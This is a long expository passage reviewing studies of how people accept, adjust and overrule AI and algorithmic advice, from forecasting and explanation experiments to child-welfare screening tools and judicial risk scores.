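Because each effect does not depend on the others, the researchers could draw it as a simple graph, such as one showing how predicted rentals changed with temperature. About half of the participants saw these graphs. Separately, the researchers assigned people to accept or reject the model as it was, to choose whether to use it with adjustments of up to 50 bicycles, or to see its predictions and use them freely. The last group made no formal choice, so the results on choosing the model come from the 180 people in the other two groups.

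| Feature | Chose the model with it | Chose the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment by up to 50 bicycles | 73.9% | 51.1% |
| Graphs of the model's logic | 63.9% | 60.2% |

The effect of adjustment was statistically significant and close to the one in the second maths-test study, which is a reassuring replication because the task, the model and the participants were different. The effect of the graphs was not significant, but that alone doesn't show that people want control and don't care about transparency.

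The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. A rough calculation from its counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the graphs on the share choosing the model, from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise. The interval for adjustment is a rise of 9 to 37 points. Adjustment probably matters more here, but the graphs could still have an effect large enough to matter to a hospital or employer.

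The graphs were also a weak form of inspectability. Participants saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and Bohlen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone studied them. The graphs showed how the model worked in general but not why it made a particular prediction. They also contained little that was new, since most people can guess that fewer people cycle in the rain. If an explanation showed that the boy's inhaler renewal relied only on pharmacy records, his mother would learn something she could not have guessed, and she could have a good reason to refuse.

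That possibility makes the share of people who choose the model a poor test of inspectability. Good information about a system should lead some people to reject it, especially when the system is bad, whereas being able to adjust it gives people a reason to accept it whatever its quality. Accuracy is a better test. People who saw the graphs were off by 109 bicycles on average, and those who did not were off by 116, a difference that could easily be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably.

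The accuracy results also differed from those of the maths-test experiment, where unlimited freedom had led to worse forecasts than a limit did. Here, the people who could use the predictions freely had the lowest average error, 100 bicycles, compared with 110 for those with the 50-bicycle limit, though this difference was not significant either. The free group may have had the lower error because everyone in it saw the model's predictions, while about a quarter of the limited group rejected the model and never saw them. Showing people a prediction may improve accuracy as much as persuading them to commit to it.

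### Control over the process

Moving a forecast by 10 percentiles is a form of outcome control, which means changing what the system produces. Process control means having a say in how the system works, for example by choosing its training algorithm. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the two in a 2023 paper, which Bohlen and colleagues cite in support of letting people choose the training algorithm to reduce aversion. If that is right, people may not need to change individual outputs to feel that they have a say.

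In practice, process control and outcome control are held by different people. A clinic uses process control when it insists on software that reads hospital discharge summaries. This protects every child whose prescription the software renews, including those whose doctor never checks the renewal. A doctor who changes one boy's renewal from 90 days to 30 uses outcome control, which helps only that boy. Physicians who want a say in whether their employer adopts AI are asking for a form of process control, as were the people who wanted to modify how an AI reasons about kidney transplants.

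Process control requires more knowledge than adjusting a forecast. Almost anyone can say that a forecast looks too high, but most doctors and nearly all patients don't know enough to choose well between two training methods. Giving people a choice they can't make well might still increase their acceptance, as the 2-percentile adjustment did, without improving the system.

### What people believe about accuracy

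In the 2015 experiments, people's confidence in the model helped explain whether they chose it. But those studies asked for one decision, while someone who uses an AI assistant every day makes many, often about very different things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed 240 people through three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI. It was a simulation, scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

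Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. In every round, people either answered for themselves or delegated in the strict sense, by letting the AI's answer stand. They then saw the correct answer, estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time and rated their confidence in themselves.

Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability, and that both beliefs mattered when analysed together. Their estimates imply that, for someone with a 50% chance of delegating, believing the AI to be 20 points more accurate would raise that chance to about 59%, while being 20 points more self-confident would lower it to about 42%. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so something else, such as a liking for technology, could explain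 part of the relationship.

Participants were also slow to learn. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their version of it gives the change in belief after each answer as

change = (result − current belief) ÷ (strength of the starting belief + number of answers seen)

where the result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take someone who thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and whose starting belief is as firm as if she had already seen nine answers. After one wrong answer she should lower her estimate by 60 ÷ 10, or 6 points. Participants typically moved about half as far as the formula required, which here would be 3 points.

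This result and algorithm aversion can both be true, though they look like opposites, because the studies used different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people's reactions to a model's errors with their reactions to a human's, while Biswas and colleagues compared people's reactions with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone could react less to an AI's mistakes than Bayes' rule prescribes and still react even less to her own. The overall figure also combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't rule out that errors weigh more heavily.

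Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. For each 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality, because a sensible person would start afresh. That seems too strict, and a modest carryover may be about right, because an AI that fails at one task gives people some reason to doubt it at another, particularly if they know little else about it.

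It can still do harm when the tasks have little in common. A mother who has seen a chatbot write excellent letters to her son's school may be too ready to accept its advice about an expired inhaler. And she will probably never learn the correct answer straight after each decision, as every participant in this experiment did.

### From test scores to medicine and jobs

All of these forecasts were numbers on a scale, so people could always change them slightly. Some medical decisions also allow small changes, such as shortening a renewal or lowering a dose. But whether an X-ray shows a fracture and whether to dismiss an employee are yes-or-no decisions. For these, the nearest equivalent is the version in which people could replace ten of the 20 forecasts, which raised acceptance by about as much as allowing small changes did. However, the ten forecasts people couldn't change could not harm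 anyone in that study, whereas a hospital that let its doctors overrule only half of the AI's diagnoses would have to justify the other half to patients.

The participants also knew nothing that the model did not. Limiting their adjustments improved accuracy because it stopped them from replacing a better forecast with a worse one. But a doctor who knows that a specialist changed the boy's treatment three weeks ago needs to make a large correction, and a tight limit would prevent it. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments can help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. The finding that limits improve accuracy therefore applies best to routine cases with complete records.

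In every one of these experiments, the person who could adjust the output was also the person who earned the bonus. A doctor can adjust an AI system's output, but the patient bears most of the consequences, and a job applicant usually can't adjust anything. Patients in the surveys were reassured by a doctor's power to overrule AI, but that reassurance depends on trusting someone else to use the power well. The forecasting tasks can explain why a doctor might agree to use an AI system, but they provide little evidence about whether her patient should be content with the arrangement.

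The adjustment experiments also did not test professionals, though Dietvorst and colleagues say that doing so would be especially informative. The participants were students and other volunteers in a university laboratory and workers from an online marketplace, who had no professional reputation or years of practice to defend. Experts may be harder to persuade. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms when making clinical predictions. Logg and colleagues found that people who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

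## Whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes

An explanation can make people accept more of an AI system's answers without helping them tell which are wrong. The bicycle experiment compared how many people chose the model and how accurate they were on average, so it doesn't show what people do when a model makes a bad mistake. Other researchers have deliberately set up such mistakes.

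### Counting both kinds of error

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject a correct answer. A study has to measure both, because a change to the interface can reduce one and increase the other.

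Suppose a doctor checks 100 inhaler requests, and software recommends renewing or refusing each one. The software is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Because there are only two options, rejecting a recommendation corrects a mistake if the software was wrong and creates one if it was right. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the screen shows | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
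|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| An explanation that persuades | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 77 |
| An explanation that helps her check | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 87 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor more accurate overall, even though she misses 15 of the software's mistakes instead of 10. The software is usually right, so almost anything that makes her agree with it more often will improve her total. She would make even more correct decisions, 80, if she accepted everything without reading it.

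Much of the early evidence that explanations help doesn't show that people caught the AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which people decided more accurately when an AI explained its answers, and found that the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations could have produced the improvement just by making people accept the AI's answers more often, whether or not those answers were right.

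### The flat with three bathrooms

In Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people who could see exactly how a model worked were worse at correcting one of its large errors. The four experiments had 3,800 participants, all recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what flats in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, most of them with help from a model. Its simplest version had this form:

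predicted price = fixed amount + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In each group, some saw a version with two facts about each flat and others saw one with eight. The predictions were the same in every version for nearly all of the flats, so any difference in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model.

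People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact version. They said they were slightly more confident in it, though this difference did not appear in a repeat of the experiment.

The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People could have spotted the problem from the formula, but those who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not. The researchers got the same result with 750 new participants after dividing all the prices by ten to rule out confusion about New York prices.

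Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. Another possibility was anchoring, where a number someone has just seen or stated pulls their next estimate towards it. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who knew the formula would have guessed high. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step, but seeing the formula still made people worse at correcting the error. When the screen warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone corrected the model more, and the harm from the formula essentially disappeared.

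It also disappeared in an experiment where people priced all the flats before they saw the model. Having to price a flat probably made them look at it properly.

The warning is appealing, but the researchers knew which flats were unusual because they had picked them. To detect unusual cases in practice, they suggest training a separate model. A message that the boy with asthma left hospital three weeks ago would help his doctor more than a page of renewal rules, but software that reads only dispensing records could not produce it.

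### Good arguments for wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues made the AI about as accurate as people, so that people would not be tempted to follow it blindly. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks and analysed data from about 100 in each version of each task. In the first task, participants decided whether beer reviews were positive, and in the second they did the same for book reviews. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

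The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the main reasons for that answer were also highlighted. The AI alone was right 84% of the time.

Overall accuracy did not change because two effects cancelled out. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The logic questions show why this might happen. The AI could not produce usable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. When the AI gave a wrong answer, participants therefore also saw a competent argument for it.

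The book reviews were an exception. There, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes in that task were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after watching it make obvious errors. (Everyone found out after each answer whether they had been right.)

The researchers also tried giving people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but did not become significantly more accurate overall; a person can doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

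### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations failed to help people catch the AI's mistakes in earlier experiments because reading them was as much work as doing the task. If checking an explanation requires reading the passage, a person might as well answer the question herself, or skip the effort and accept the AI's answer. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice about effort, and people will check more when checking takes less effort or when they gain more from being right.

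Five studies with 731 people used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI proposed, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. If the exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall somewhere.

In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance on the AI in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which had 50 squares on each side. Following a coloured line and looking for a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

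Further studies varied the effort and the reward separately. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted route instead of the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"). They also accepted fewer when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

This is good evidence that explanations can help, but the mazes were an unusually favourable test. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that people could recognise without any expertise. A language model's explanation of a wrong medical answer may contain no such flaw, or one that only a specialist would see. The reasoning that a language model displays also often differs from the process that produced its answer, as Keswani and colleagues warn, so checking each step may not reveal where the answer went wrong.

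The time it takes to check an explanation also matters. If a doctor has sixty requests waiting, an explanation that takes four minutes to check is unlikely to change what she does, however seriously she takes her responsibilities.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this. Some people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

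The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. The figures below are for picking out the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI and explanation shown at once | AI with a step that makes people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
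| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately did better overall than people without AI. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they were right only 8% of the time, compared with about half the time for people working alone. The steps that made people think raised this to 27% and cut the share who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. That is a large improvement, but they still did far worse on those questions than people working alone.

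Total accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse on the questions the AI got right. The figures imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%. This tradeoff would be pointless for low-stakes decisions, but it makes sense where accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, as when a wrong renewal could harm the boy and a needless query only means a phone call for his mother.

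The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them. The flat-price experiments strengthen the case for it, because seeing the formula stopped doing harm once people had set their own prices. Answering first also records what the person thought before the AI influenced them, and a hospital could use that record to find out whether its doctors were changing right answers to wrong ones.

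Getting this benefit takes more effort, and participants rated the versions that made them think as more complex. People who said they trusted the AI more, or liked their version more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who let staff try several versions and bought their favourite could easily end up with the one worst for catching mistakes. The gains were also uneven. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, while the rest went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

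### Doctors and wrong advice

Most participants in these experiments were online workers with no special knowledge of the task. The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that doctors get more out of explanations, even though they have a better chance of noticing a wrong answer. In JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported that image explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

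The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, it could have come from taking another look at the scans. These overall accuracy figures could also mask the two opposite effects that Bansal and colleagues found.

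The review rates only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In the one it describes as most rigorous, researchers randomly assigned each of 118 people to one of three types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different conclusion, scored higher than the other two types on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not clinicians, and a merely persuasive explanation would also produce trust and satisfaction.

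Some studies that found explanations helpful never gave participants incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's diagnosis was correct, and lists this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it improves their accuracy, so an improvement can't show that the explanations helped them judge the advice.

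Random assignment solves this problem only if researchers randomise the relevant factor. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American doctors proposed how to manage a patient with chest pain, shown on video, and worked with an AI system. The researchers randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman. This is a sensible way to look for bias in doctors' decisions, but it doesn't test whether doctors catch faulty advice.

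To test whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes, a study needs some wrong advice and a way of knowing what the doctors would have decided without it. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses left out the correct one in eight of 16 cases, and half of the 22 doctors worked without the list. This design can measure the harm a bad list does, but not whether an explanation would have reduced it. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* had GPs (family doctors) diagnose ten skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis, and told them only afterwards that some of the AI's diagnoses were inaccurate. Withholding this matters because a doctor who knows about planted errors will look harder than she would in her clinic.

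It can also be hard to say which advice is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* studied intensive-care doctors as they treated simulated patients with sepsis. Other doctors tried the six cases first and agreed with 93% of the ratings of AI recommendations as safe or unsafe. Accepting "unsafe" advice was therefore occasionally a defensible choice, unlike following wrong directions in a maze.

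### Experts working with language models

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied expert trivia players who received advice from language models. The 23 players, some of whom had been on national game shows, competed in teams over 24 matches. The 16 AI systems were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then chose a final answer.

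The teams seem to have been very good at this. They gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases, and failed to adopt an AI's correct answer in 3.9%. But the 1.7% covers only cases in which the team already had the right answer. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of those cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues' definition would also count accepting those wrong answers as overreliance, although a team with no better answer loses little by guessing.

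Agreement from an AI system misled teams more than any other signal. When a team's answer was wrong and one of the AI systems gave the same answer, the team failed to switch to the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. An AI's second opinion may be least useful to a doctor when it matches her own, because it gives her no reason to look again.

Explanations seldom decided the matter. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what teams relied on when they revised their answers:

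| Reason for the revised answer | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| The AI systems agreed | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
| An explanation | 4.4% |
| A confidence score | 2.2% |

Teams that relied on confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time. Gor and colleagues also report that teams that followed the AI systems when they agreed were always right. This seems to conflict with their finding that teams sometimes dropped correct answers when both systems agreed on a wrong one. The two results may come from different sets of decisions.

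The researchers then tested how well each of 57 features of the explanations, on its own, predicted whether the AI's answer was correct and whether players chose it. The best signs of a correct answer were that the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accurate as a predictor) and that its reasoning was coherent (72%). Players were drawn to other features, such as quotations (70% accurate as a predictor of their choice) and wording close to the question's (66% for similar meaning and 63% for shared words). Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question, was among the six best predictors of both correct answers and players' choices.

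Explanations helped one team catch an AI system's mistake. One AI system gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, noticed that the second cited the text of the question, and correctly switched to that system's answer.

These are correlations, so they don't show that adding citations would improve anyone's decisions. A language model rated the features that best predicted correctness, and people might not be able to judge coherence as well during a match. The predictions are also only moderately good. About 59% of the AI answers were correct, so someone who assumed every answer was correct would be right that often without reading any explanations.

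When the two AI systems disagreed and one was right, teams improved from picking the right one 27% of the time early on to 75% by the end. The game kept showing players which had been right, so they had a chance to learn which systems to believe and when.

### Reasons that people already hold

People may also like an explanation because it appeals to their values. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the advisers would say something like this:

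| Recommendation | Reason | How often people preferred this type of adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the family time | Being there is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Keep the family time | You stay free for a bigger offer | 29% |
| Take the promotion | The money is how you will care for your children | 40% |

Participants preferred the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it appeals to what they care about. Many participants may also have simply agreed with the recommendation. The researchers inferred each person's "own" decision from the questionnaire, and someone who cares a great deal about her children might well think she should take the promotion.

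The preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% when the AI would only advise to 38% when it would act on their behalf. People found an adviser that shared their reasons attractive to consult, but they were not always willing to delegate to it.

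The dilemmas had no correct answers, so participants had no errors to catch. The study still raises a worry about personalised AI. A system that knows a mother puts safety first could describe either renewing the inhaler or refusing it as the safe choice. An explanation that convinces her because it matches her values doesn't help her judge which inhaler her son should have.

### What a person can actually check

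An explanation lets someone check an answer if the explanation would look different for a wrong answer, and if spotting the difference takes less work than solving the problem again. The route through a large maze meets both conditions. The written arguments for the logic questions don't meet the first condition, because the wrong options came with equally polished arguments. A map of the pixels that influenced a diagnosis shows which part of the image the AI relied on, but a radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is a tumour.

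Citations can meet both conditions, which supports the doctors who told Wolters Kluwer that they wanted to see sources. But someone has to open the source, because a quotation that nobody looks up only makes an answer sound more convincing. The trivia players were attracted to the quotations themselves.

People can't tell from a citation, even an accurate one, what information the system lacked. If the app cites the boy's last prescription, his doctor can confirm in seconds that the citation is correct, but the boy will still get the wrong inhaler. A dated list of the records the software used would help more, because his mother could see at once that the hospital's were missing. None of these experiments tested such a list, but it would work much like the warning about the unusual flat, by sending people back to the facts of the case.

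A full explanation of how a model works is probably most useful to people who test it before anyone depends on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with their trick question by reading the same formula that failed to help their participants. They saw how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and made up a flat with too many bathrooms. A clinic choosing renewal software could do the same by finding out which records it uses and then testing it on the case of a child who has just come out of hospital.

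## What people do with deployed systems they can overrule

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally gave child-protection workers wrong risk scores for real families, which would be unethical to do as an experiment. Since 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a reported family. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and workers consider this estimate alongside other information.

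The tool shows workers a score from 1 to 20, which they can overrule. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but workers can still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of the "mandatory" cases, so they overruled the tool in about a third of them.

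During those months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low, though usually only slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was applied by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of all cases with the label.

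Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. These overrides were probably right, because investigators went on to open a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range. When scores were too high, workers showed little sign of correcting them except at the very top of the scale. A worker who fears missing a child in danger has more reason to check a low score than a high one, because the burden of an unnecessary investigation falls on the family.

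The workers may not have noticed any errors. They could hear the details of the call and open the county's records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed, so they may have formed their own view of each family. Among cases that should have received the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

But the tool did change their decisions. Workers investigated 58% of such cases before it arrived and 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%. If the displayed score made no difference, it is hard to explain how the tool could have caused that increase. Its arrival may have led workers to pay more attention to family histories in general, including in cases where the score was wrong.

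The screen showed a score without an explanation or the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen a list of those facts. They also think workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, making them worse at catching low scores.

### Overruling the tool and the racial gap

Workers who departed from the tool also investigated Black and white families at more similar rates than they would have by following the tool alone. Cheng and colleagues reported this in 2022, then repeated the calculations after the county sent them better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the new figures. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the county investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk.

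| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have led to many more investigations, which could by itself widen the absolute gap between Black and white children. But the relative gap would also have been larger, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% more likely when workers decided with its help.

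But the first two rows are nearly the same. Workers "reduced" the tool's disparity largely by continuing to investigate Black and white children at about the rates they had before. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool had no significant effect on racial disparities. However, in a study accepted for publication in May 2026, Rittenhouse and her co-authors found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children, both in investigations and in removals from home. A simple before-and-after comparison can miss this effect if people also start reporting different families.

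Workers gave reasons for discounting the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes one who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". An old conviction may still help predict whether a judge will remove a child within two years, but the worker was asking whether the child was in danger now.

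For the same reason, it is unclear whether workers or the tool were more accurate. In the team's first analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%. With the better data, the tool was right for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. They also note that these figures measure workers against outcomes the tool was built to predict, and that the decisions affect those outcomes. For example, a county is unlikely to remove a child whom nobody visits, so dismissing a report makes the dismissal more likely to look correct.

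### Whether children were better off

A trial in Colorado avoided part of this problem by following children through hospital records. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups, and social workers could see risk scores from 1 to 20 for only one of them. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. Consulting the score was optional, and teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

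The score mostly summarised the family's past contact with child protection and did not reflect the new allegation. Workers knew this and had practised with examples. A child with no history could score low, but the law still required an investigation if the report clearly alleged sexual abuse. Another child could score high because of years of earlier reports, even if the new one described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect.

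Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit, including emergencies and drug-related visits, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, but did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores.

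Grimon and Mills looked at the notes that teams wrote during their discussions and found that access to the score changed what they discussed. Teams seem to have paid more attention to what the score left out, such as who lived in the home and whether the family's circumstances had changed. Having the history in a single number may have saved them the effort of piecing it together. The score helped even when workers departed from it, so a log of how often they agreed with it would not have shown this benefit.

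The effect on the combined measure is only just statistically significant, and Grimon and Mills specified its six parts in advance but not how they would combine them. Hospital visits are also an indirect sign of abuse. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who had the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they based this on a simulation because letting an algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

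The county also gave its workers unusually good conditions for overruling an algorithm. Five people heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, and they had information they knew the algorithm lacked. A doctor working alone through sixty renewal requests may have neither advantage.

### The families who get the score

In both counties, the power to overrule belonged to staff. Families in Allegheny couldn't contest a wrong score because they and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website. During the software fault, parents could therefore have faced an investigation partly because of a miscalculated score, with no way of finding out.

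*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites earlier research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of predictive tools. Brown and colleagues interviewed affected communities in 2019 and, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, found that people's sense of fair treatment depended on whether and how the agency told them about risk, and on their general distrust of the child-welfare system. A better algorithm would do little to reduce that distrust, and a parent who distrusts the agency is unlikely to be reassured by its staff's power to overrule the score.

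Asking people how to make a tool fairer also assumes that the agency will use one. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead asked affected people whether agencies should use these tools at all.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

Judges in several American states see a score when they decide on bail or a sentence, and they can depart from it. A reform in Kentucky introduced a recommended default for bail based on a risk score, and judges' departures from it made racial disparities worse. Albright found in 2019 that judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to the review of this research in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

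De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes of the wider gap. Individual judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from a lenient one. This second cause could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated defendants in his own court alike.

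Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges who had risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Lee and colleagues report that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants even when their scores were high. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety that its designers had expected.

Whether the judges were wrong to be lenient depends on what a sentence is for. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but many people think they are less to blame for what they do. If a sentence should only prevent crime, the judges were ignoring useful information, but if it should also reflect blame, they were considering something the score was not meant to measure. Similarly, the hotline workers who ignored an old conviction were not necessarily predicting less accurately, because prediction was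 only part of their job.

Judges also seem to catch some mistakes more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that understated the risk. In both settings, people may look hardest at a recommendation when following it could lead to the kind of mistake they most want to avoid. If so, the power to overrule protects against some errors much better than others, depending on who holds it.

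Lee and colleagues report that, in a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, providing risk assessments before trial hardly changed judicial decisions or what defendants did afterwards. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

Counting overrides can also miss part of what professionals do. Brayne and Christin observed a police department and a criminal court and found that people resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools came into use, discretion tended to move to parts of the work that were harder to see. For instance, a prosecutor who dislikes a score might change the charge before the case reaches the judge, and the records would then show that the judge followed the recommendation.

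### Two scores for the same college applicant

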